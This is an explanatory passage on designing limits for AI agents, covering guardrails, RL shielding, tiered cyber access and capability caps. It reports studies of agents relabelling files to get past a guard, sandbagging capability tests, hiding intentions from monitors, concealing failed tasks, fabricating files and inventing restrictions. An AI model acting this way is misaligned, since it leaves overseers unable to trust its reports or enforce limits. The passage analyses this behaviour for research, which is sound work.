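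Because an update can change W, Dube proposes a certificate that records the version tested, the estimated gain from lying, the number of draws and the level of confidence. To avoid a new test after every small update, the provider publishes a figure that exceeds the estimate by a margin s. An update that changes no action by more than Δ uses up at most 2LnΔ of this margin, where n is the number of agents and L again measures how sharply payoffs respond to actions. The provider tests again before the margin runs out. If the changes sum to B over the agent's lifetime, the provider needs at most 2LnB/s + 1 tests, rounded up. For example, if L is 1, n is 2 and the margin is 2, the provider can release updates without a new test until the agents' actions may have changed by a total of 0.5.

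The saving depends on knowing Δ, the largest change in the agent's action after any report. The provider can calculate Δ for a bidding formula. For a language model, finding the report with the largest change is another open-ended search, so testing every new version may be safer. Users have even less information when a provider updates a model without telling them. Dube accessed most of the 25 models through names that a provider can redirect to a newer version at any time, so the measurements describe those models as they were between 11 and 14 July 2026.

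### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers in that field have dealt with the same design choice for years, and they call the guardrail a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) distinguishes a "preemptive" shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, from a "post-posed" shield, which filters the agent's choice.

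The difference can grow when a task takes many steps. Suppose a robot can reach a shelf in 10 steps through a door or in 14 along a corridor, and a safety rule bars it from the door. A robot that knows the rule takes the corridor. A robot that doesn't know it walks 6 steps to the door, where the shield stops it, then walks back and takes the corridor, for a total of 26 steps. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this weakness in shields that developers add to a robot after training. Most are designed to interfere as little as possible, so they step in only when the robot is about to do something unsafe, and the safe action they force may be a poor one.

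*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), the main comparison of these approaches, tested three methods on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. Masking offers the agent only safe actions. Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, and replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the agent's choice. All three kept the agents safe, but replacement performed better on average than masking or projection across five learning algorithms.

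This doesn't contradict the placement proposition, because the agents trained with the shield in place. When the shield repeatedly replaces an agent's unsafe choices, the agent can learn what those choices lead to, and in time it takes the limit into account when choosing. Krasowski and colleagues improved performance further by deducting some reward whenever the shield intervened, which gave the agent a clearer signal of the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the part of the system that estimates the value of actions should learn from the action the shield lets through. Otherwise it would credit an unsafe choice with the results of a safe one. The models in Dube's main test could not adapt this way, because they never saw what the guardrail did to their bids.

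With masking, the agent doesn't have to spend its training discovering dangers. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated world with an adversary that tries to catch the agent. The shield computes in advance which moves are too risky against an adversary that plays as well as possible, so the agent can concentrate on its task. These experiments show how placement affects an agent's performance, but none of them involves a principal who reports a type, so they provide no evidence about lying.

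OpenAI's change from refusals to safe completions resembles moving from cancelling bids to letting the agent look for the best permitted bid. A refusal is the same fixed substitute no matter how much a partial answer would have been worth, whereas a model trained on safe completions learns the limit as it learns to answer. Dube lists measuring W from a model's own refusals among the open problems.

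### What happens after a denied action

A guardrail can also reject an action, tell the agent so, and let it choose again. In the auction, an agent told that its bid of 100 is too high could bid 80 instead, and the user would be as well off as if the agent had known the limit from the start. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested how often language-model agents recover this way.

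In the main experiment, an agent works for an organisation called Alpha and has up to six actions to get a specialist to process a confidential file. Sending the file to a more capable specialist at another organisation, Beta, is worth 10, but the rules forbid it without approval or authorised removal of the sensitive parts. Sending it with approval is worth 9. Using Alpha's own specialist is worth between 2 and 10, depending on the version of the task. Four models, from Google, Mistral, OpenAI and DeepSeek, went through 384 episodes under each of six sets of rules, four of which appear below.

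| Rules | Episodes in which the file wrongly reached Beta | Tasks completed within the rules | Completed within the rules after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 46 | 332 | No blocks |
| Detailed written rules, no enforcement | 0 | 365 | No blocks |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 | 22 of 32 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 | 44 of 51 |

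The guard that checked the original permission blocked at least one action in 51 episodes, and in 44 of them the agent still completed the task by a permitted route. Agents under this guard completed slightly more tasks than agents that had only the written rules and never attempted a violation. In this setting, denying an action usually delayed the agent by a step or two but didn't stop it from completing the task. A guard that ended the episode at the first violation would have prevented the same harm, but the agent would not have completed those 44 tasks.

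Letting an agent try again after a block also lets it try to get around the rule. The other guard relied on the file's current label, which the agent could change by relabelling or summarising the file. After this guard had blocked them, agents still sent the file to Beta in 8 of 32 episodes. In one case, a DeepSeek model recognised that the rules blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and then sent it. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations under this guard, and two of the four models committed none, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

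The written rules made agents safe but somewhat reduced the value they obtained. Abdullah X also scored each episode by the value of the chosen route, with small deductions for blocked actions and other friction. Agents under the stricter guard averaged 6.78 and agents with the written rules 6.24, although both groups completed nearly the same number of tasks. The wording of the rules probably explains much of the gap, because it requires the agent to use Alpha's own specialist whenever one is available, even when that is worth 2 and asking for approval would yield 9. An agent choosing among permitted actions relies on a description of what is permitted, and a description stricter than the actual rule further reduces what the agent can achieve.

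Telling an agent about a limit can affect its choices in other ways. In a separate experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and a cap reduced any request above 30 to 30. The cap never changed, but only some agents knew what it was. Among agents that needed less than 30 units and were told to serve their own principals, none of 256 requested exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, and 7 did when it was visible. When agents were told to maximise the total benefit to all four, 2 requested exactly 30 with the cap hidden and 16 did with it visible. Adding a sentence that told agents to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what they needed reduced both the 7 and the 16 to zero.

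## Permissions that depend on what is reported

A limit-setter can vary the permitted set, allowing some people more than others depending on what they report about themselves, or some agents more than others depending on how they perform in tests.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, an agent explains a software weakness in detail only to people who say they are protecting their own systems, and gives everyone else a general answer. If the provider can't check this claim, attackers will make it too. By the taxation principle, each user is choosing from a menu that contains both answers, so the provider has in effect offered the details to everyone except people who are unwilling to lie or don't know which claim to make.

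If an agent serves its user, permitting additional actions never makes her worse off, because she can ignore any she doesn't want. If an unverifiable claim is enough to unlock those actions, any user can make it without losing anything, so it can't be used to tell users apart. Such claims are useful for telling users apart when they want different things. If a nurse wants dosing tables and a patient wants plain advice about the same drug, neither gains by posing as the other.

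### Who can pose as whom

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies the case where each type can make only some of the possible claims. M(θ) is the set of types that type θ can claim to be without the principal detecting a lie. Every type can report itself truthfully, so M(θ) always includes θ. M(θ) contains every type if the principal can verify nothing, and only θ if it can verify everything.

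For the cases in between, Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* requires that

if θ₂ is in M(θ₁) and θ₃ is in M(θ₂), then θ₃ is in M(θ₁).

Suppose that whenever one type of agent can pose as a second, and the second can pose as a third, the first can also pose as the third. Then the revelation principle holds, so the principal loses nothing by using only rules that make honesty optimal for the agent.

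The principle can fail when the condition isn't met. Suppose a provider wants to give a security tool to people with at least one year of professional experience. Applicants prove their experience with a letter from an employer. An applicant can get a letter for either her true experience or one year more, but no letter covers more than two years. Someone with no experience can therefore claim none or one year, someone with one year can claim one or two, and someone with two years can claim only two. This breaks the condition because someone with no experience can claim one year, and someone with one year can claim two, but someone with no experience can't claim two.

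If the provider accepts claims of one year, people with no experience will make them. If it accepts only claims of two years, exactly the right people can get the tool, but those with one year have to lie to get it, and any who refuse lose access that the provider wanted them to have. No rule based on the claim alone can give the tool to only the right people and also let them be honest, because people with no experience can also claim one year.

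The example has the same structure as one of Green and Laffont's. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, uses theirs to show how to restore honesty by separating what people say from the evidence they must present. Here, the provider asks applicants how long they have worked, and asks anyone who answers one year or more for a letter covering two years. An applicant with one year of experience can then answer truthfully and still produce the letter. The provider has to know how far letters overstate experience, but it no longer needs applicants to lie about their own experience.

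Without such a separation, finding the best rule can be very hard. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even if there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large problem of this kind quickly. But many credentials satisfy Green and Laffont's condition. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) considers evidence that people can hide but can't fabricate. Someone with three certificates can pose as someone with two by withholding one, or as someone with one by withholding two.

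### Checks that sometimes fail

Identity checks let some false claims through. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) therefore gives each type a probability of passing each test. How well an imperfect check works depends on what happens to people who fail it.

Suppose a detailed answer is worth 10 to any user and a general answer 4, and the check accepts 20% of false claims. If people who fail still get general answers, a false claim is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 on average, so anyone who wants the details does better by lying than by making no claim, which is worth 4. Someone who can try five times, with an independent chance each time, has a 67% chance of success. If people who fail lose their accounts and get nothing, a false claim is worth only 2 on average, which is less than making no claim. Ball and Kattwinkel note that with severe enough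 punishments, an imperfect check would work almost as well as a perfect one.

But honest people can fail checks too. An independent researcher with no employer to vouch for her might have only a 30% chance of passing. If she loses the account when she fails, applying honestly is worth 3 to her on average, so she does better not to apply.

A check can be worth having even without punishments. In the earlier example, each of 95 defenders loses 6 by getting a general answer instead of a detailed one, and each of 5 attackers can do damage of 200 with a detailed answer. Removing the details for everyone had a net benefit of 430. Suppose instead that everyone applies once for detailed answers, and that 76 of the defenders and 1 of the attackers pass the check. The other 19 defenders lose 114 in total, and the check prevents damage of 800, for a net benefit of 686.

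### Capable agents that pose as weaker ones

An agent may be able to hide abilities but not fake them. Ball and Kattwinkel cite Myerson's 1984 example of a good pianist, who can play badly on purpose, and a bad one, who can't play well. With such agents, a principal can reserve a benefit for those who pass a test, but not for those who are unable to pass, because able agents would fail deliberately to get it.

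Bergemann and colleagues apply this to AI agents in their paper's first example. They keep the model in which an agent with bias b rents computing capacity for a firm and always wants to rent b more than is best for the firm. The agent now also has a capability, c, and can't take any action above c. The firm tests the agent and caps its actions according to its score. An agent can get the score of any weaker agent but not of a stronger one.

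No agent gains by underperforming if and only if the cap never falls as capability rises. If a lower score led to a higher cap, a more capable agent would get the lower score on purpose. If the cap never falls, underperforming cannot gain the agent any more permitted actions.

Suppose there are two types of agent. The weaker type has a capability of 0.6 and a bias of 0.1, and the stronger has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.5. The stronger agent is so biased that the firm would do best to hold it to 0.5 every day.

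| Agent | Ideal cap | Firm's expected loss at the ideal cap | Firm's expected loss at a cap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (capability 0.6, bias 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.0267 | 0.0267 |
| Stronger (capability 1, bias 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0880 |

If the firm announces these ideal caps, the stronger agent sandbags by scoring 0.6. This gets it the looser cap and lowers its own expected loss from 0.333 to 0.243. The firm then loses 0.0880 with this agent, about 0.005 more than if it could impose the cap of 0.5. The firm loses exactly as much if it sets a cap of 0.6 for both types, but the stronger agent then has no reason to underperform, so the firm at least learns what the agent can do.

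A common cap of 0.6 is the best workable choice if at least three in eight agents are of the weaker type. If fewer are, the firm should lower the cap for both types, to about 0.56 when one in four is weaker.

The loss is small here because the weaker agent can't do much, so its ideal cap is fairly tight. If its capability were 0.9, its ideal cap would also be 0.9, much further from the stronger agent's 0.5. With equal numbers of both types, the best common cap would be about 0.64. The firm would then lose 0.011 on average because it can't tell the types apart, compared with 0.002 in the original example.

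If the two types swap biases, the conflict disappears. The weaker agent's ideal cap is then 0.5 and the stronger agent's is 0.9. The weaker agent would like the looser cap, but it can't pass the test required to get it.

### When testing helps

Bergemann and colleagues' third proposition covers a whole range of capabilities, with bias depending on capability in any continuous way. If the firm knew an agent's capability, its best cap would be

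min{c, 1 − b(c)},

the smaller of what the agent can do and the usual best cap for its bias. A firm that has to rely on a test can do as well as one that knows the agent's capability exactly when this ideal cap never falls as c rises. In general, the best workable cap is

1 − √z(c),

where z(c) is the curve that fits the squared bias most closely, by least squares, among curves that never rise with capability and never fall below (1 − c)². The first restriction keeps the cap from falling with capability, and the second keeps it from exceeding what the agent can do. There are three main cases.

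- If bias falls as capability rises, the firm can use the ideal cap for every agent.
- If bias rises with capability, the test is worthless. The firm does equally well with a single cap, a*, for all agents. If even the most capable agent's ideal cap allows everything it can do, no cap is needed. Otherwise a* = 1 − √(average squared bias of agents whose capability exceeds a*).
- If bias first rises and then falls, the firm should give one cap to a group of agents in the middle of the range and looser caps to the most capable.

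Bergemann and colleagues illustrate each case with a particular formula for bias. The next table applies their result to those formulas for agents with capabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, assuming all capabilities from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely.

| As capability rises, bias | Biases of the three agents | Ideal caps | Best workable caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 |
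| Rises | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Rises, then falls | 0.08, 0.48, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.92 | 0.50, 0.57, 0.92 |

In the last row, the firm gives the middle agent more freedom than the firm would like, because some less capable agents are well aligned and need that freedom. The most capable agent is also well aligned and can prove its capability by passing the hardest test.

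These results cover only rules that set an upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that other permitted sets can do better, although caps came close to the best in their simulations. Capability also determines bias in this example, so a test of capability reveals both. If equally capable agents could have different biases, the firm wouldn't be sure which cap to set even if the agent took the test honestly. The assumption that an agent can't fake strength may also be wrong, since a model that saw the test questions during training could score above its real ability.

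### Evidence that models sandbag

AI companies' safety policies often call for stricter protection as capability rises. If stricter protection means fewer permitted actions, such a policy rewards sandbagging. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra could, without step-by-step human guidance, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this made Astra the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and meant that it needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

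Astra evidently performed well enough to trigger those safeguards, but this is weak evidence about how common sandbagging is, because a model that successfully hides its abilities just looks weaker. Experiments provide more direct evidence, and Bergemann and colleagues cite many of them. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues and OpenAI both found that models deliberately did worse when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to further training that removed the ability. In 2025, van der Weij and colleagues showed that a model can do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping its scores on general tests, and that a password can restore the hidden abilities. Somebody has to build a model with such a password, so this result shows that models can sandbag, but not that they do so unprompted.

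A model must be able to recognise a test to sandbag only when it matters. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. Anthropic's 2026 reports found that Claude Opus 5 could also tell the two apart when asked, but rarely said whether it thought it was being tested in more realistic tests. They also found that a partly trained version of a model related to Mythos 5 had become more aware of whatever was grading it as training went on.

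Developers' attempts to draw out hidden abilities tend to fail, according to Bergemann and colleagues. Further training may not help either, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen an ability that the model never uses. Jang and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can exploit this by not using the ability during training. Tice and colleagues had a more hopeful result in 2024, when they added a little random noise to models to expose hidden abilities. If such a technique worked reliably, the stronger agent in the two-type example could no longer pose as the weaker one, and the firm could impose both ideal caps.

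Sandbagging can develop in a model that doesn't understand its situation. If developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect, the models that remain will tend to be those whose misconduct goes unnoticed. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Singh and colleagues reported in 2026 that models often gamed coding tasks even though their reasoning contained no explicit plan to deceive. A developer who looks only for stated plans could therefore miss this misconduct.

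Together, these findings support the assumption that capable models can pose as weaker ones, and that some do when they have a clear incentive. They don't show how often models sandbag when nobody has told them what depends on the score.

A developer can also learn about an agent after deployment. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends Bergemann and colleagues' model to relationships that last many periods. It distinguishes verification, which limits what an agent can claim about itself, from monitoring, which produces evidence about the agent's type or behaviour. When permissions depend on this evidence, the prospect of more freedom can give the agent a reason to behave well.

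In one of Tian's examples, the agent's private information changes gradually, so what it knew at the beginning matters less over time. The part of the control policy that exists only to offset this initial advantage shrinks by a constant proportion each period. This is a reason to give an agent more autonomy in stages, but not necessarily at a steady pace, because the principal may also need restrictions because of actions it can't observe.

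### Tiered access in 2026

AI companies have begun to tie users' permissions to verified identity. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which uses automated identity checks so that individuals face fewer obstacles when they ask for help with security work. It also gave a limited set of organisations access to more permissive models. In April it added further tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI had trained for additional security work.

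OpenAI later made Trusted Access part of a wider programme called Daybreak. When it reviews an application for access, OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can help strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. In OpenAI's Codex app, an approved user can turn on reduced refusals for a particular request. Her permissions then depend on her account as well as her wording, so she should have less reason to search for a wording that avoids a refusal.

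According to its help pages, OpenAI intends the access for defensive work on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. An identity check can't establish that a user's work meets these conditions, because a consultant with a real employer and a good record could still probe a system without its owner's consent. But the check does give OpenAI someone to hold responsible. OpenAI can close the account of a customer it catches, who would then need a new identity to return. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* quotes the company as wanting access "grounded in verification, trust signals, and accountability".

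Anthropic was more restrictive with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely. About 40 organisations had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A short list is harder for an attacker to get onto, but it leaves out most defenders. In the example with 95 defenders and 5 attackers, suppose a list admits 10 defenders and no attackers. It prevents 1,000 in damage, but the other 85 defenders lose 510 in total, so its net benefit is 490, compared with 686 for the identity check. The list stops one more attacker, though, so it becomes the better choice if each attack would do more than 396 in damage. The two companies' policies could therefore differ simply because Anthropic expected misuse of its model to do more harm.

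In June, Anthropic publicly released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), President Trump ordered that foreign nationals not use the models, and Anthropic took both offline within days to comply. Fable was still offline for all users two weeks later. People can prove their nationality more easily than their purpose, but a provider that hasn't collected that proof can't quickly tell which customers it may serve. If Anthropic was in that position, it had to choose one permitted set for everybody.

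Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, objected that other publicly available models posed the same risks as Fable. He based this on an analysis by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. If he is right, attackers could have switched to another model, so taking Fable offline prevented little harm. Defenders could have switched too, so losing Fable would have hurt them less.

OpenAI released Astra in September with several tiers of access. Organisations in the Daybreak programme got access first and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, but only a small group of trusted testers would get the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed and reports that the company significantly strengthened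 the protections against harmful cyber actions.

OpenAI has acknowledged that these limits will also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses in their systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many legitimate applicants it turns away, or how often its models wrongly refuse users in each tier. The refusal rates from the student cyber defence competition are not a substitute for these figures, because they come from 2024 models and from students who had no way to verify their role.

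## Agents that may only advise, and agents whose actions are blocked

A firm that doesn't trust its agent to act can let it recommend an action and keep the decision for itself. This is the strictest limit in common use, short of not using the agent at all. The agent then can't do anything that the firm wouldn't do. But the firm depends on what the agent tells it, and a biased agent has a reason to exaggerate.

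The firm rents between 0 and 1 units of computing capacity a day. Only the agent sees the right amount, θ, and it wants the firm to rent θ + b. Suppose b is 0.1. If the firm believed every figure, the agent would recommend 0.1 too much. If the firm expected this and subtracted 0.1, the agent would add 0.2, and so on. The firm therefore can't simply believe any exact figure the agent gives.

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel prove that a biased adviser who can send only such messages reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the state lies in. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can credibly report "low" or "high". The firm rents 0.15 if it hears "low", which means that θ is below 0.3, and 0.65 if it hears "high", which means that θ is above 0.3. If θ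 is 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers 0.15 for any lower θ and 0.65 for any higher θ, so it never gains by lying.

With more intervals, the agent must be indifferent in this way at every boundary, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals, the lowest has a length of 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. This must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

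2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The firm's expected loss is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the firm would lose if all the intervals had the same length, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven intervals, and a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. At 0.25 or above there is only one, so the advice conveys nothing. Even with a small bias, the firm might ignore the agent, which would then have no reason to say anything useful. The formula with the largest possible N therefore gives the best result the firm can get from advice.

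### When acting beats advising

The next table compares the firm's expected loss from the best possible advice with its loss when the agent acts.

| Bias | Intervals | Agent only advises | Agent has full discretion | Agent acts under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

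Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, unless the agent's bias is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In this example, advice is informative only if there are two or more intervals. N² − 1 is then at least 3, so the second term of the loss formula alone is at least b², which is the whole loss under full discretion. The firm would therefore do better to let the agent act whenever its advice would be informative. The better aligned the agent, the larger the loss from advice relative to the loss from full discretion. With a bias of 0.01, the loss from advice is 33 times as large.

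Advice does badly because the firm can still override it. If the firm could commit to renting whatever the agent recommended, up to 0.9, it would lose only 0.0087, the same as under the best cap. A manager who approves every recommendation in effect gives the agent full discretion, but correcting the recommendations for bias gives the agent a reason to make them less informative.

In Dessein's comparison, advice is the better choice when the bias is large. The last row of the table is such a case, and there the firm does best to ignore the agent unless it can impose a cap.

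Advice can also work better than a cap if the firm can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the agent can prove θ, for example with usage records, but may stay silent. If the firm rents nothing when the agent is silent, the agent does best to prove θ, because the firm will then rent θ, which is closer to the amount the agent wants than 0 is. The firm learns θ exactly and loses nothing, which no cap can achieve.

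Irreversible actions are another reason to have the agent advise rather than act. With a bias of 0.1, letting the agent act saves the firm 0.0208 a day compared with letting it only advise. Suppose the agent sometimes malfunctions and does permanent damage of 20, which a person reading its recommendation would have prevented. If this happens more often than about once in 960 days, the expected damage exceeds the saving.

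The comparison also assumes that the agent adjusts its messages to how the firm will use them, which an AI agent may not do once its training is finished. If it always recommends θ + 0.1, a firm that knows this can subtract 0.1 and lose nothing. If the bias is either 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability, subtracting the average leaves a loss of 0.0225, about half of the 0.0468 under the best cap. This advantage may not last if the developer keeps training the agent on whether users accept its recommendations, since the agent could then learn to exaggerate more.

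### Agents that learn too little

In the earlier example, the president gave the minister a reason to learn by banning the compromise policy. Szalay's 2005 result also applies to decisions about amounts, where removing the middle of the range can make an agent gather more information.

Suppose the firm's agent has no bias, but learning θ adds 0.1 to its loss. Without learning, it would rent 0.5 and expect a loss of 0.0833, so it doesn't learn. Now suppose the firm bans every amount between 0.36 and 0.64. An agent that hasn't learned θ then rents 0.36 or 0.64, and its expected loss rises to 0.1029. An agent that learns θ expects to lose 0.1018, which is 0.1 for learning plus 0.0018 from days when the right amount is banned. The agent therefore learns, and the firm's expected loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0018. A similar gap hurt the firm when the agent already knew θ, so whether to ban the middle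 depends on how the agent gets its information.

The ban is harder to maintain if the agent only advises, because an agent that has learned nothing can say so, and the firm would then want to rent 0.5. For the ban to work, the firm must also commit to not renting 0.5 itself.

### Agents that hide options

An agent may also know of options that the principal doesn't know about. Armstrong and Vickers (2010) gave the standard model of this problem, in which the principal announces which projects it would accept and the agent proposes one of those it has found. According to *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026), that model lets the agent propose only one project and requires the principal to answer with a firm yes or no. Gan and Li's model lets the agent disclose several options and lets the principal's response involve chance. The agent can conceal an option but can't invent one, and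 once it discloses an option, the principal knows what it is worth to both of them.

Suppose a firm asks its agent how to move its records to a new system. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. Every agent knows plan A, which is worth 4 to the firm and 6 to the agent. Half of all agents also know plan B, which is worth 9 to the firm and 2 to the agent. If the firm chooses the best plan it hears about, agents that know B don't mention it, and the firm always gets 4.

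If the firm knew that its agent had found B, it could refuse to act until the agent proposed B. The agent would then propose it, since 2 is better than 0. If the firm doesn't know, it has the following options.

| Firm's response to plan A alone | Firm's payoff if the agent knows only A | Firm's payoff if the agent knows both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
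| Accept one time in three | 1.33 | 9 | 5.17 |

If the firm accepts A one time in three, an agent that proposes A gets 2 on average, the same as it would get from B, so it no longer gains by hiding B. The firm sometimes turns down a plan that would have benefited it so that it can hear about a better one. If fewer than about 35% of agents know B, the firm loses more than it gains this way and should always accept A.

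Gan and Li prove a general version for agents that can be ranked by capability, where a more capable agent knows everything a less capable one does and more. An agent discloses all its options if disclosing more never lowers its payoff, much as an agent has no reason to sandbag if a higher score never leads to a tighter cap. The best rule divides agents into ranges. In some ranges the principal chooses as if it had known the agent's options, and in the others every agent gets the same payoff however much it discloses. The principal gains from finding more options itself, because it then depends less on the agent, but the agent can end up worse off.

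### Blocked agents that report success

An agent that cannot complete a task still has to tell its principal what happened. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 200 tasks that each contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool for reading files. The instructions didn't openly pressure the agents or encourage them to lie. The researchers named the agents' misreporting "upward deception", after employees who hide failures from their superiors. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

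| Obstacle | How often the agent failed to disclose it |
|---|---|
| The agent can't open the file | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the necessary information | 76.4% |
| The agent can't open the file, but a similar one is in the same folder | 53.6% (used the similar file without saying so) |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% |
| The file doesn't exist online | 60.7% |

When the requested file didn't exist, agents made one up and passed it off as the original in 45% of cases. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if the made-up file contained any hint that it wasn't genuine. When a file couldn't be opened, GPT-4.1 concealed the failure in 27.5% of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. GPT-5 always disclosed that a file didn't exist, but when it couldn't download a file, it didn't say so in 72.5% of cases.

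Reports like these are cheap talk if the principal can't check them. Suppose one task in five fails, and the agent reports success after every success and after 62.5% of failures. A report of success then lowers the principal's estimate of the chance of failure only from 20% to 13.5%.

Guo and colleagues studied malfunctions rather than rules, but *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) included denied permission as the obstacle in 20 of its 100 tasks. Six models were each shown a tool call that had already failed and asked for the final answer. With no special instructions, they falsely claimed success in 22.8% of 1,200 responses. Among the three models tested first, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 85% when the user insisted on a choice between given answers and close to zero when the request was neutral.

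Guo and colleagues also found that agents left more failures undisclosed when the answer had to take a particular form, such as one of several listed options. When they dropped such requirements, which many of their tasks had, the share of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An agent that must pick A, B or C has no place to report that it couldn't open a file, just as the advertiser in the earlier example had no field for her true values.

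### Limits that the agent can't see

A guardrail can refuse a request openly, or it can remove information without marking the result as a failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, compared the two using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the model for an exact value, such as an account balance, and gave it a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool reported an error, the model never answered dishonestly under their standard prompt. When the tool reported "ok" but returned a redacted value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest.

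This count includes answers that repeat the redaction mark as if it were the balance, a careless error that would hardly deceive anyone. The contrast still matters to anyone setting an agent's limits, because a guardrail that silently blanks out data creates the conditions in which the model did worst.

An agent may also blame a restriction that doesn't exist. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models tools that returned empty or broken results without an error message. Under a neutral prompt, the models almost never explained the missing data by inventing a privacy rule or other restriction. When Singh added a standard instruction to protect privacy and security, they invented one in 15 of 380 responses, 9 of which concerned medical records. A user who receives such an answer may look for a way around the invented rule while the real fault goes unrepaired. The models were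 older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the rate may differ for current systems.

### Incentive, habit or error

Some of these false reports are probably errors. Sethi and colleagues' model was honest when the tool reported a failure but did badly when it had to recognise the failure on its own. Error can't explain every case, however. In Guo and colleagues' logs, one agent recorded that it had found no dose for a medicine and then gave a specific dose anyway.

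The best evidence about incentives comes from *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions, a neutral one and an otherwise identical one that added a reward, a threat, weak checking or conflicting demands. Tools that failed returned explicit error messages. In the tasks that required tools, the average rate of deception across nine models rose from about 10% without these pressures to 51% with them. Rewards produced the highest rates in eight of the nine models.

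Agents therefore report differently depending on what the prompt says about consequences, but it is less clear that they were weighing what they stood to gain. When Xu and colleagues added a threat, conflicting demands and weak checking to tasks that already offered a reward, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and its rate of open refusal rose from 24.2% to 57%. An agent that lied for gain should lie at least as often when it has more reasons to, unless it suspects a test. Xu and colleagues think the combination made the manipulation obvious and so triggered the model's safety training.

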